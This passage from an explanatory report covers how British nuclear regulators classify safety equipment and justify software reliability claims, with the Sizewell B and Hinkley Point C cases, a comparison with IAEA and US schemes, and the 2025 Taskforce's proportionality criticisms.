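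A test also has to cover the whole function. Starting the cooling pump by hand does not test the sensor and logic that should start it after a fault. Where a complete test is not reasonably practicable, ONR expects an equivalent way of proving the function, such as a series of overlapping tests. Staff should inspect or revalidate the pump after any event that might have damaged it.

Maintenance can invalidate qualification. If a technician replaces a seal with one of the same size but a different material, the original steam test may no longer apply. The operator should replace qualified seals before they exceed the age the laboratory simulated.

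Licence condition 22 covers modifications to existing plant. In TAG 94, ONR expects the scrutiny of a modification to reflect the category of the functions and the class of the equipment it affects. Even a small change can therefore need close scrutiny. For example, replacing the cooling pump's motor with a heavier one could invalidate the earthquake analysis and overload the backup supply. Fitting the same motor to the filter pump might need only a routine engineering check.

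### When no suitable code exists

New materials and designs often have no codes, because codes develop from experience. ONR expects the operator to first derive an approach from codes for similar equipment with comparable safety significance. If that is not possible, the operator has to rely on experience, tests and analysis, in as much depth as the class requires.

A plastic storage tank illustrates the difficulty. Plastic may resist a corrosive liquid better than steel, but there may be no nuclear design code for plastic tanks. Defects can be harder to find, the tank may crack with little warning, and an impact can weaken it without leaving a mark. For a Class 3 tank, the operator might adopt an industrial code and add some inspections. For a Class 1 tank, the operator might need long-term tests and independent expert review, and could reasonably decide that steel is easier to justify.

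Where a non-nuclear code covers most of what is needed, the designer can add requirements to it. Salisbury allows extra requirements through the company's internal standards. For instance, a nuclear designer might buy an industrial pump and also require material tracing and an earthquake test.

Sometimes only one feature of a design is new. Rolls-Royce treats the use of potassium hydroxide in its reactor's coolant as novel, so it has set up test programmes to check that materials perform no worse than they do in the usual coolant chemistry for pressurised water reactors.

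### Older plant below its modern class

Many British facilities were designed before the present schemes existed. A periodic safety review may find that a cooling pump from the 1970s, built to an industrial standard, is the principal means of delivering a Category A function. Under ONR's modern standard, this pump would be in Class 1, so the operator has to justify the shortfall.

The operator should still record that the plant needs a Class 1 pump, because relabelling the old one as Class 3 would only hide the problem.

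In a sensible review, engineers would compare the pump with modern codes, look for single failures and check whether anyone ever qualified it for accident conditions. They could then fill some of the gaps by examining the casing, testing old seals or reanalysing the supports with current methods. If the original records are missing, they might have to take samples to find out what the pump is made of.

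A good operating history helps, but it is easy to overrate. Testing the pump every month for 40 years without a failure would give 480 successful starts. Even if the pump's condition had not changed in that time, this record would show with 95% confidence only that it fails at most about once in 160 demands, which is well short of Class 1. The tests also took place in a cool, dry room, so they are little evidence of how the pump would behave in steam.

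The operator then has to consider improvements, such as replacing the pump, adding a second one with a separate power supply, or building a wall to protect it from fire and flooding. If a full replacement would be grossly disproportionate, a cheaper measure might still be reasonably practicable. The plant's remaining life affects this comparison, because a new pump reduces risk for 30 years at one site and only three at another.

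## Software and smart instruments

A pump's parts wear out, so engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a similar pump will fail. Software, which does not wear out, fails when it receives inputs that its designer or programmer handled wrongly, and the mistake may have been there since the first version.

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes an example from EDF Energy, which operates British nuclear power stations. A monitoring device had to raise an alarm if the readings from strain gauges changed by more than 60 units over seven seconds. In tests, it missed some changes that were only just fast enough to require an alarm. The device had an undocumented feature that rounded its time setting down to a multiple of five seconds. A strain that rises steadily by 60 units in seven seconds rises by only about 43 in five, which would explain the missed alarms.

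This is a systematic fault, one caused by a mistake in design, programming or configuration. Every copy of the device with the same settings would miss the same changes, so a second or third copy would add no protection. The fault would not appear in component failure data either, because no component had failed.

Engineers also learn less from testing software than from testing most mechanical equipment. A steel bracket that holds 10 tonnes will also hold 9. A trip program could work at 299 °C and 301 °C and still fail at exactly 300 °C, because a programmer wrote "greater than" instead of "at least". *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reported on this problem for the government's nuclear safety advisers. It concluded that the effects of changing a program are hard to predict, and that engineers must assume even surprisingly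 small programs contain design faults.

### Two bodies of evidence

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), usually known as TAG 46, explains to inspectors how an operator can justify relying on software. Without such a justification, the operator should claim a pfd no better than about 0.3, as if the system failed nearly one time in three. ONR applies the same approach to programmable logic chips, because designing them is about as complex as writing software.

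The justification has two parts:

- Production excellence is evidence that the developer worked to a high standard from the first specification to the commissioned system. It covers design practice, quality management and a test programme that checks every function.
- Independent confidence-building measures are checks on the finished product by people independent of the supplier. They examine the software itself, the way the supplier produced it and the supplier's tests.

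Strong evidence in one part may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound. The independent checks normally start only after the manufacturer has finished its own, because their results might not apply if the program later changed.

If the independent checks reveal many faults, they cast doubt on the quality of production. ONR then expects the operator to correct the faults, re-examine the production process for similar mistakes, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. This is reasonable, because checks that find many faults have probably missed others.

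An operator may also find gaps in the production record. ONR expects it to fill each significant gap with a compensating activity aimed at that weakness. For instance, if the manufacturer never tested a program's individual modules, they could be tested now. For a minor gap, other evidence may be enough, such as staff CVs in place of a formal training programme.

The operator cannot count the same evidence twice. If it uses static analysis to compensate for poor module testing, any static analysis in the independent part has to be suitably different, perhaps done with another tool.

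### How much an operator can claim

ONR links each class to a safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508, a general industrial standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and each has its own recommended techniques. ONR's guide figures are:

| Class | Techniques expected at first | Initial claim (pfd or failures per year) | Best claim if the evidence supports it |
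|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

To claim 10⁻² instead of 10⁻¹ for a Class 3 system, an operator might rigorously apply all the relevant SIL 1 techniques and some from SIL 2.

The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies to any single computer-based system, so no such system can be credited with reliability in the top part of the Class 1 band, which extends to 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and colleagues had supported a limit of 10⁻⁵ where duplicate channels run identical software, but warned that complex or novel systems might need a more modest one. ONR leaves open whether better software engineering will one day justify a claim below 10⁻⁴.

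### What each technique can reveal

Compliance with standards shows whether the developer used recognised methods. The main standards for control and instrumentation are:

| Standard | Subject | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61226 | Ranking of functions and systems | Nuclear power plants, all categories |
| IEC 61513 | General requirements for systems | Nuclear power plants, all classes |
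| IEC 60880 | Software | Category A functions |
| IEC 62138 | Software | Category B and C functions |
| IEC 62566 | Programmable logic chips | Category A functions |
| IEC 60987 | Computer hardware | Classes 1 and 2 |
| IEC 61508 | Whole systems, hardware and software | Class 3 hardware, and nuclear facilities other than power plants |

The editions of the nuclear standards that ONR cites date from 2009 to 2015. IEC 62138 has a newer edition (IEC, 2018), so an operator should check for later editions instead of relying on those listed in TAG 46.

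A developer can comply with a standard and still write a faulty program. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues judged that compliance with the standards of the time could not, on its own, confirm that a system was fit for purpose. The standards have since changed, but ONR still expects independent checks in addition to compliance.

In static analysis, engineers examine a program without running it, usually with the help of software tools. Control flow analysis can find instructions that never run or a loop with no exit. Data flow analysis can find a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. The most rigorous form is a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. Static analysis can expose a fault that appears only for one rare combination of inputs that a tester might never try.

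However, proving that code matches its specification does not help if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and colleagues found that mistakes made at the specification stage generally have the most serious effects. Analysing source code also cannot reveal errors that a compiler introduces when it translates the code into machine code. For Class 1 systems, ONR therefore expects engineers to convert the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification.

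Dynamic testing means running the system and checking what it does, which can reveal timing or hardware problems that are hard to find by reading the code. ONR expects tests to exercise every line of a program at least once, but this is a fairly weak check. If a program contains 20 either/or decisions in a row, two tests may be enough to try both branches of every decision. Yet the program has more than a million possible paths, and a fault might appear on only one of them.

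Independent reviewers can question assumptions that the designers have stopped noticing, including their interpretation of the specification. How thoroughly the operator applies each technique depends on the class:

| Technique | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A design review may be enough | Control flow and data flow analysis as well | Boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors as well |
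| Test coverage for safety systems | Every line | Every branch as well | Paths through the program as well |
| People who verify the work | Someone who did not do it | Someone who did not do it | A separate department, ideally with its own line management |
| Separate review of the chosen confidence-building measures | Not specified | Possibly | Expected |

Testing continues after installation. ONR suggests about 400 hours of repeated hardware tests before plant commissioning begins. The complete system then needs a longer trial on site, for example 12 months for a Class 1 reactor safety system, before operators introduce radioactive material.

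### How many tests are enough?

Statistical testing is a form of dynamic testing that can support a numerical claim. Engineers generate random tests that resemble the demands the plant will make, and count the failures.

Suppose the true pfd is *p*. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim with confidence *C*, the engineers need enough tests that a system with a pfd of *p* or worse would have a chance of no more than 1 − *C* of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* gives:

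*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Rounding up to whole tests gives:

| Claimed pfd | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR expects high confidence, such as 99%, when statistical testing is part of the case for the equipment, but accepts 50% for best estimates in a PSA. At Dungeness B power station, engineers ran 395 tests without a failure on replacement software for the data processing and control system, which supports a pfd of 10⁻² with 98% confidence.

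At one minute each, 46,050 tests would take 32 days of continuous running. A pfd of 10⁻⁵ would need about 460,000 tests, or more than 10 months. But much of the work is in designing the tests and building the equipment to run them. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes research on running the software on simulated hardware, which could let engineers run many tests at once.

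The calculation is valid only under several conditions:

- The tests must represent real demands in the right proportions. Suppose 1% of real demands involve a very rapid loss of pressure, and the software always fails on them. Its true pfd is at least 10⁻², but it could pass 46,050 tests that left out rapid losses of pressure.
- The engineers must judge every result correctly. They need an "oracle", a reliable way to work out what the system should have done. If the oracle misses half of all failures, tests that appear to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ support only 2 × 10⁻⁴.
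- The tests must be independent of each other. Each should start with the system in the same state, or an earlier test could affect the result.
- The software and its settings must be the same as on the plant. If a test fails and the developer corrects the program, the engineers have to start counting again.

Statistical testing also applies only to systems that respond to demands. It cannot support a failure rate for a control system that works continuously.

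### The protection software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system, as The Independent reported before it opened. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989).

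The two systems together needed a pfd of 10⁻⁷. ONR gives the typical division as 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, so the simple hardware carried the more demanding claim. The arrangement also suits the frequencies of the faults, because both systems together reduce the frequency of an unprotected fault to 10⁻⁷ a year when the fault occurs once a year, and the primary system alone can do so when it occurs once in 10,000 years.

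The software was large for its purpose. Its protection functions took up about 100,000 unique lines of source code, according to IAEA figures quoted in The Shape of Code's *street cred has no place in guidelines for nuclear power stations* (2013). Each guardline, or redundant channel, also had around 100,000 lines of configuration and calibration data. Virus Bulletin (1993) quoted an assurance that operators could not add new code and could at most change calibrations. Littlewood and colleagues regard calibration data as another form of software that needs equal care, so this assurance is weaker than it sounds.

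The independent assessment of the software included static analysis of the completed program, which Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. The analysts used a set of tools called MALPAS. Ward also cites work by two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the station's operator, on showing that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code.

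The Independent reported that members of the official advisory committee on nuclear safety feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults, and that the secondary system would not provide sufficient backup. The British Computer Society also raised concerns in an open letter. Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of its safety-critical software group, praised Nuclear Electric's work but told The Independent that it was "unsatisfactory" to rely on 100,000 lines of code. Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

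Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the nuclear inspectorate had already refused to let the software operate without an acceptable safety case. In Hansard (1993), a minister said that the inspectorate saw no safety issues in the society's letter beyond those already being addressed.

Both sides had valid arguments. Nobody could show that 100,000 lines of code were free of faults, but a claim of 10⁻³ does not require that. The concern about backup was harder to answer, because the secondary system did not cover the rarest faults and the plant relied on the computer alone for those.

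Littlewood and colleagues wrote that, in recent British experience, the demonstration had also been very expensive for each safety function, given the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted. They recommended that the organisations involved record the lessons while people still remembered them.

At Hinkley Point C, the newer station in Somerset, engineers are again using both testing and mathematical proof. Modern Power Systems reported that the engineering company Atkins would carry out the largest formal proof yet with MALPAS. In March 2024, ONR inspected functional testing of the Class 1 protection system at a facility in Germany and described testing as a significant part of the safety justification (ONR, 2024).

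### Smart instruments

A power station also contains many small devices that run software, such as sensors, relays, valve positioners and motor drives. ONR calls these smart devices if they have a limited function that the user can configure but not otherwise change. A replacement for an old electromechanical relay may well be a smart device, even though it does the same job.

Smart devices are simpler than a reactor protection system, but an operator may find it harder to get evidence about them. Their makers sell mainly to general industry, seldom follow nuclear standards, and may treat the source code and development records as commercial secrets.

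British operators therefore usually assess the maker's development process against IEC 61508, at the SIL that corresponds to the device's class. They compensate for significant gaps and then choose independent checks. ONR gives an example of how the checks could increase with class:

| Check | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type tests, commissioning tests, maintenance records, previous use and hardware failure analysis | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
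| Static and dynamic analysis of the source code | As appropriate | Suitable | Suitable |
| Certification by an independent body, with evidence | As appropriate | Suitable | Suitable |
| Statistical testing | As appropriate | As appropriate | Suitable |
| Independent assessment of functional safety and review of software tools | As appropriate | As appropriate | Suitable |

ONR's Class 1 example covers only SIL 3. A claim of 10⁻⁴, the strongest for software, always needs a SIL 4 system, so a smart device assessed as in that example could not support it.

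ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for devices of every class. If the maker of a Class 2 device still refuses after the operator has made all reasonably practicable attempts, statistical testing may be an acceptable alternative. For a Class 3 device, a broader range of other checks may be enough. At the lowest level, a claim of 10⁻¹, the operator may be able to use published results from an accredited test house as evidence of good production, after checking that they apply to the device.

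Four of EDF Energy's cases, which Kuball describes, show how this works in practice:

| Device | Reason for extra testing | What the engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays protecting the motors of gas circulators, which move a reactor's coolant | Confidence in operation, realistic settings and checks for false trips | Statistical tests and targeted functional tests | Supported a pfd better than 10⁻² |
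| Controller for a steam pressure relief valve | Limited access to evidence about production | Simulated pressure changes and compared the device with a model and the old controller | Found a wrong setting, then passed after correction |
| Strain detector and alarm unit | The existing qualification of each device was not enough for a pfd of 10⁻² for the two together | About 3,000 statistical tests on the alarm unit and more than 3,000 on the detector | Found the rounding problem and slower responses than expected |
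| Variable speed drives for gas circulators | Significant gaps in the development process and an unusual use | Varied starts, run-ups and restarts while the motor was slowing down | Passed, with no numerical claim from the tests |

The relay tests cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took around two years, partly because of Covid restrictions. Using the manufacturer's facilities and expertise saved time and money.

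The strain detector and the alarm unit both have to work, so their probabilities of failure add. After the engineers corrected the detector's settings, new tests produced no failures. By the formula above, 3,000 successful tests support a pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. Two such results add up to about 3 × 10⁻³, well below the 10⁻² required. That calculation assumes the tests were representative, but the engineers had used simplified patterns of strain based on expert advice.

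Kuball calls the speed drive tests enhanced functional testing. The engineers chose situations that worried them instead of sampling situations in proportion to how often they would occur. This can be a better way to look for a suspected weakness, but it cannot support a figure for the probability of failure on demand (pfd).

The settings of both the valve controller and the strain detector did not suit the job, because the engineers lacked information about how the devices worked. A certificate for either device would not have revealed the mismatch, since the same device could work well elsewhere. ONR accepts generic assessments that cover several uses, but expects the operator to show that the device also suits the particular application.

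A relay might also contain features that the plant never uses, such as a communications function. The operator has to show that these features cannot interfere with the safety function, or assess them as if they were safety functions. The operator also needs a plan for updates, since a replacement with the same model number might contain different software.

### When one system is not enough

A second, diverse system may help less than expected if it also runs software, because two separately written programs can fail together. Their programmers may have worked from the same mistaken specification or found the same part of the problem difficult. Littlewood and colleagues thought that different designs could improve reliability, but called extreme claims based on complete independence "not believable".

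In TAG 46, ONR describes the independence of two complex computer-based systems as an open question despite significant research. If a Category A function needs diverse systems and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects another not to be. It may accept two computer-based systems as a special case, after a full analysis of how they could fail together.

ONR is also wary of operators combining small claims for several low-integrity control systems, because this could make a fault seem so rare that the function protecting against it looks less important. ONR normally allows such systems a combined claim of no better than about 10⁻¹ in any one fault sequence.

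In its 2026 draft of the principles, ONR keeps the main elements of this approach but states them more briefly. Under the new principle, EDS.21, ONR expects operators to manage the risk of systematic faults wherever a safety system relies on software or programmable logic. They should use recognised standards, suitable quality management and independent assessment, and the assessment should be deeper and more independent for stronger reliability claims. They should analyse random hardware failures separately.

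If an operator cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system, the draft allows it to use diverse systems and set a less demanding target for each. The design must make it possible to show that the systems do not share systematic faults, for example because they use different technologies. Unlike TAG 46, EDS.21 does not state a preference for one of the systems to work without a computer. An operator might therefore propose a microprocessor alongside a programmable logic chip, although ONR currently treats both as software.

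EDS.21 also leaves out the 2014 edition's strong recommendation of statistical testing and its requirement for compensating measures. Inspectors can still find both in TAG 46, which is due for its next major review in December 2026.

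## Comparison with other schemes, and the dispute over proportionality

A designer who brings an existing reactor to Britain usually has a full set of safety classes based on another country's rules or on the IAEA's guide SSG-30. Those classes can differ from ONR's even for identical pumps and pipes, and changing them can require new equipment and larger buildings. Such changes are part of a wider dispute about whether British regulation is stricter than the risks justify.

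### How the IAEA ranks functions

Like ONR, the IAEA recommends three categories of function and three classes of equipment, but it accepts schemes with more or fewer. It numbers its categories 1 to 3. To categorise a function, the analyst considers the consequences of its failure, the frequency of the event that calls for it, and its part in bringing the plant to a controlled state or a safe state. In a controlled state, the plant has stabilised and the immediate danger has passed. A safe state comes later, when the plant can stay shut down and cooled for a long time.

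The IAEA measures consequences on a scale of three levels, using the worst outcome that could follow if the function failed:

- High severity means a release above the limits the regulator accepts for design basis accidents, or physical conditions beyond the acceptance criteria for those accidents.
- Medium severity means that a release or a physical condition exceeds the limits for events expected during the plant's life.
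- Low severity means doses to workers above authorised limits.

The severity and the purpose of the function together give the category:

| Purpose of the function | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a controlled state after an expected event or a design basis accident | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reach and maintain a safe state | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Limit the harm in conditions beyond the design basis | 2 or 3 | Not categorised | Not categorised |

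In the IAEA scheme, equipment starts in the class with the same number as its function's category. ONR classifies each item by how much the plant relies on it, so one Category A function can have equipment in all three classes. The IAEA treats backups as functions in their own right. A backup to a category 1 function falls in category 2 if the plant needs it to prevent core melt in conditions beyond the design basis. A second means of shutting down a reactor could therefore be in Class 2 under either scheme.

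### Where the two schemes can disagree

The two schemes could put long-term cooling in different categories. Suppose a fault shuts down a reactor about once in 10 years. Automatic systems stabilise the reactor, and a separate pumped system then has to remove the decay heat for months. If nothing removed the heat, the fuel would eventually melt, and people off the site could receive far more than 100 mSv.

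ONR's charts point to Category A for a dose that high and a demand that frequent, with the main pump in Class 1. Under the IAEA's table, a function that maintains a safe state can be category 2 at most, so the pump starts in Class 2.

Both organisations then allow for the time available. ONR lets an operator count it only once, in either the category or the class. The IAEA's table already ranks the function lower because it acts late, and the designer may also lower the pump's class because of the time available, after showing that the pump will be reliable enough. The same pump could therefore end up in Class 3 because the designer had counted much the same delay twice.

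The schemes differ even more over accidents that harm only workers. ONR puts the pipework of its radiography source tank in Class 1, because a leak could kill an operator. The IAEA places all worker doses above authorised limits, including fatal ones, in its lowest severity level, so a literal reading of its guide would put the pipework in Class 3. The IAEA wrote the guide for power reactors and expects other facilities to adapt it, so a laboratory should not copy the table unchanged.

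The IAEA also gives more credit to other equipment than ONR does. For events expected during the plant's life, it tells the analyst to assume that every other independent function works correctly, and says that this avoids "over-categorization". If a reactor lost its normal water supply and had two independent ways to replace it, an analyst using the IAEA's assumption could find that losing one of them did little harm, because the other would still work. An analyst following ONR would usually assume that nothing else works, and so would find that the fuel overheated.

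So a designer can follow the IAEA's guide faithfully and still have ONR question the design's safety classes. The guide also reflects experience only up to 2010, and the IAEA left the lessons of Fukushima for a later revision.

### What changed when the EPR came to Britain

The EPR, the French-designed reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C, went through generic design assessment, a voluntary process in which British regulators examine a design before a developer applies to build it at a particular site. AREVA NP and EDF issued the first version of their classification chapter in January 2008 and rewrote it completely twice:

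- In March 2011, they adopted Categories A to C and Classes 1 to 3, and applied the method consistently to buildings as well as equipment. They also took account of a proposed change to the control and instrumentation systems, and revised the classification of the mechanisms that drive the control rods.
- In November 2012, they aligned the criteria for the categories with the international standard IEC 61226. They also added requirements for how groups of equipment should work together, a section on ALARP and a check of the classes against the PSA.

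AREVA NP and EDF worked from the draft that became the IAEA's SSG-30, and the final version of their scheme combines ONR's categories with IAEA ideas, including the controlled state. The regulators accepted the design in December 2012. A foreign designer can therefore keep much of its own method, as long as the result satisfies ONR.

Changing the plant itself cost much more than changing the chapter. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) compares Hinkley Point C with Flamanville 3, the French plant EDF based it on. John Fingleton, an economist, wrote the report as head of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the Prime Minister had asked to propose reforms.

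Flamanville 3 has two protection systems that differ enough from each other to satisfy the French regulator. For Hinkley Point C, the designers added a third, which uses analogue electronics instead of computers. They also put the air conditioning that cools the control equipment in a higher class than at Flamanville. Fingleton lists the results:

- Each of the two reactors needed 76 more equipment cabinets.
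- The control panels in the main control room doubled in size.
- The extra cabinets and the higher class both called for more air conditioning equipment, which added two floors to the buildings that house the safety systems.
- The analogue system took more than a decade to design.
- The additional equipment and larger buildings added "hundreds of millions" to the cost.

The third system exists because ONR prefers one of the diverse systems to work without a computer. In November 2009, the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint statement objecting that the EPR's original design connected the control and safety systems too closely. Finland's EPR, at Olkiluoto, also has a hard-wired backup, but France accepted a different solution. The analogue system was therefore a choice about how much diversity is enough, on which competent regulators differed.

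The difference over air conditioning is harder to explain, and Fingleton does not give the reason. ONR and the IAEA both expect designers to classify support systems to match the equipment they serve, so the two countries may have differed less over the rule than over how long the electronics could work without cooling.

Fingleton's account also does not show how much the higher class alone cost. It gives one figure for the equipment and buildings together, and each of the two design changes increased the effects of the other.

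### The American alternative

American regulators have tried to reduce the burden of classification by letting plants use PSA to relax it. In Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a consultant who worked on two American research projects describes the US approach to safety as deterministic and compliance-based, and the British one as more probabilistic and goal-based. For classification, the contrast is almost the reverse, since ONR relies mainly on deterministic analysis while the American rule 10 CFR 50.69 gives PSA a central role.

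US plants traditionally divide equipment into two groups. "Safety-related" equipment is what the plant relies on in design basis events to keep the coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down or limit a release. In Britain, the term instead refers to operational systems that also benefit safety. American safety-related equipment needs special treatment, such as nuclear quality assurance, environmental qualification and extra testing. Other equipment mostly has to meet only ordinary industrial standards.

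The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted 10 CFR 50.69 in 2004. A plant that chooses to use it ranks equipment by risk as well, which gives four groups:

| | Significant for risk | Of low significance for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: keeps its special treatment | RISC-3: loses much of its special treatment |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: the plant checks that its treatment supports the performance assumed in the PSA | RISC-4: keeps ordinary industrial treatment |

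The plant has to assess whole systems, not just a few expensive valves, and it must preserve defence in depth and show that any increase in risk is small. A panel of experts reviews the results. For RISC-3 equipment, the plant no longer has to meet the full nuclear rules on quality assurance and qualification, but it still needs reasonable confidence that the equipment would work in a design basis accident. At least once every two refuelling outages, the plant also has to review operating experience and, if necessary, update the PSA and the rankings.

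Two measures from the PSA help show whether an item is significant. One is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which the item fails. The other is how many times higher the core damage frequency would be if the item never worked. NEI 00-04, industry guidance that the NRC endorses, sets the main thresholds at 0.5% for the first measure and a factor of two for the second.

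Suppose a PSA gives a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Sequences in which a valve with a pfd of 0.004 fails contribute 4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 0.2% of the total. If the valve never worked, the total would rise to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1.5 times the original. The valve is below both thresholds, so it could move to RISC-3.

But if the valve's true pfd is 0.04, its share is about 2%, four times the threshold, so an error in one failure rate made the ranking wrong. This is the main objection to relying on PSA, and it is especially serious for equipment that rarely operates, because its failure rate may rest on very little data. A PSA can also leave out some hazards and operating states. Under the rule, it need only cover faults inside the plant at full power, so plants may use other methods to judge the importance of equipment in fires, earthquakes or shutdown.

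Relaxing the requirements on many items at once could make all of them less reliable, through cheaper parts or less testing, and the combined effect could matter even if each item is unimportant alone. Under the guidance, the operator should therefore recalculate the risk with the failure rates of all the low-significance items multiplied by a factor such as three. A sequence that needs two of these items to fail independently then becomes nine times as frequent. This partly answers the objection that PSA figures already assume a certain standard of equipment, but the factor of three is a judgement, rather than a measurement, of how much relaxed treatment might raise failure rates.

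The South Texas Project power station tried the approach under exemptions that the NRC granted in 2001. Vogtle, in Georgia, received the first approval under the rule itself in 2014. The share of equipment that such a plant moves to RISC-3 shows how much special treatment it can drop. To show that safety has not declined, the plant also has to compare the same items' failure rates before and after the change.

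This is feasible for common items. If 1,000 valves each have four tests a year and a pfd of 10⁻³, staff should see about four failures a year. If the pfd tripled, they would see about 12, and would probably notice within a year or two. They would learn almost nothing from the same tests about how the valves perform in hot steam or an earthquake. The rule relaxes qualification for those conditions, among other requirements, so the reliability record provides the least evidence about the relaxation that matters most.

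British practice has no direct equivalent of RISC-3. ONR accepts that PSA can sometimes justify a lower class, but an item that is the principal means of delivering a Category A function starts in Class 1 even if it contributes very little to the calculated risk. RISC-2 is closer to British practice, because ONR also expects PSA to identify functions that should be in a higher category.

### The Taskforce's criticisms

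The Taskforce published its final report in November 2025, with 47 recommendations. Fingleton argues that British nuclear regulation puts process before outcomes and often leads to decisions out of proportion to the risk. The report blames operators, regulators and government. It does not propose replacing the three classes, and mostly criticises how people choose and apply standards.

The most direct criticism is of over-specification. The Taskforce saw "many examples" of specially designed items, from bolts to cranes, where commercial products would have been enough. It says the results are expensive and difficult to operate and maintain. It also found that operators applied nuclear standards to ordinary industrial hazards just because those hazards were on a nuclear site.

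ONR's classification scheme should already prevent some of this, since Class 3 equipment can often follow industrial codes. But parts inherit their system's class by default, so an engineer who wants to buy an ordinary bolt for a Class 1 pump may have to show that it doesn't contribute to the safety function. If that analysis costs more than a special bolt, the engineer has a good reason to buy the special one, and repeating that choice across thousands of parts could become very expensive.

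Fingleton also criticises the use of relevant good practice, the established standards and methods that operators use to help show that risks are ALARP. Operators often treat it as compulsory, and the latest design tends to set the standard for the next. Two examples come from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Japanese design:

- Some ONR inspectors objected to the height at which the plant would lift spent fuel, and cited the 30 cm limit at Sizewell B as good practice. One alternative needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the challenge had taken significant time and money.
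- The designers added high-efficiency filters to two ventilation systems. By Fingleton's account, the benefit was a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters saved 0.0001 mSv, about 1/800 of the dose from a transatlantic flight.

Neither case depended on a safety class, but the same thing can happen with classes. If one designer puts an air conditioning system in Class 1, an inspector may ask the next designer why theirs is only in Class 2. The plants may differ enough to justify the lower class, but the second designer then has to prove that they do.

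The report also describes how the Atomic Weapons Establishment successfully argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new facility, saving about £94 million and nine months. Fingleton believes operators seldom make such arguments because they expect extra safety work to cost less than a dispute with the regulator. Many contracts also reimburse suppliers for their costs, which weakens the incentive to object.

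Several of the recommendations could affect classification even though they do not mention categories or classes:

| Recommendation | Proposal | Likely effect on classification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Government defines tolerable risk, and regulators treat very low risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to | Fewer arguments for raising the class of minor equipment |
| 7 | Regulators review their numerical targets, and operators identify the relevant good practice | More freedom to justify an unusual scheme or standard |
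| 8 | The law asks whether a measure is proportionate, instead of whether its cost is grossly disproportionate | Easier to reject a higher class because of cost |
| 10 | Operators separate nuclear hazards from conventional ones | Fewer ordinary items built to nuclear standards |
| 42 | ONR makes greater use of reviews by trusted foreign regulators | Foreign classes more likely to survive |

Recommendation 6 concerns the framework behind ONR's dose levels, in which regulators regard some risks as unacceptable, others as tolerable if they are ALARP, and the lowest as broadly acceptable. For members of the public, the broadly acceptable risk of death from a work activity is one in a million a year. Regulators assume that the risk of fatal cancer from radiation rises in proportion to dose, by 5% per sievert. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.02 mSv a year, ONR's 2014 objective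 for normal operation.

Fingleton considers that figure far too low, since the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources. Fingleton also criticises designers and inspectors for treating such objectives as targets. Defenders reply that inspectors use the objectives only to decide when to stop asking for more. ONR has since proposed higher levels in its draft principles.

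### How ONR and the government responded

In its reply to the Taskforce's interim report, ONR (2025) accepted much of the criticism. It agreed that a healthy system needs timely challenge and said it was considering ways to assure operators that disagreement would not count against them.

Regulators and industry agreed new ways of working in February 2026, according to ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). They recognised that there may be several valid ways to show that risks are ALARP, and called for evidence in proportion to the hazard. They also encouraged the use of relevant good practice and previous decisions, so operators do not have to analyse everything from first principles.

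That position and Fingleton's complaint about good practice both make sense, although they seem to conflict. Accepted practice saves work when the new plant resembles the old one, since an operator installing a standard pump, for example, can adopt a known code. Accepted practice creates work when the plants differ, as with the Sizewell B lifting limit. The difficult part is deciding whether a practice is relevant, and the Taskforce wants operators to take the lead on that.

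In June 2026, ONR replaced two guides on safety cases with a single one, TAG-001. According to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, the aim is to make safety cases practical documents that operators use to run their plants safely. The change could shorten the explanation of why an item is in its class, but it doesn't move equipment between classes, because the guide that sets out the classes, TAG 94, remains in force.

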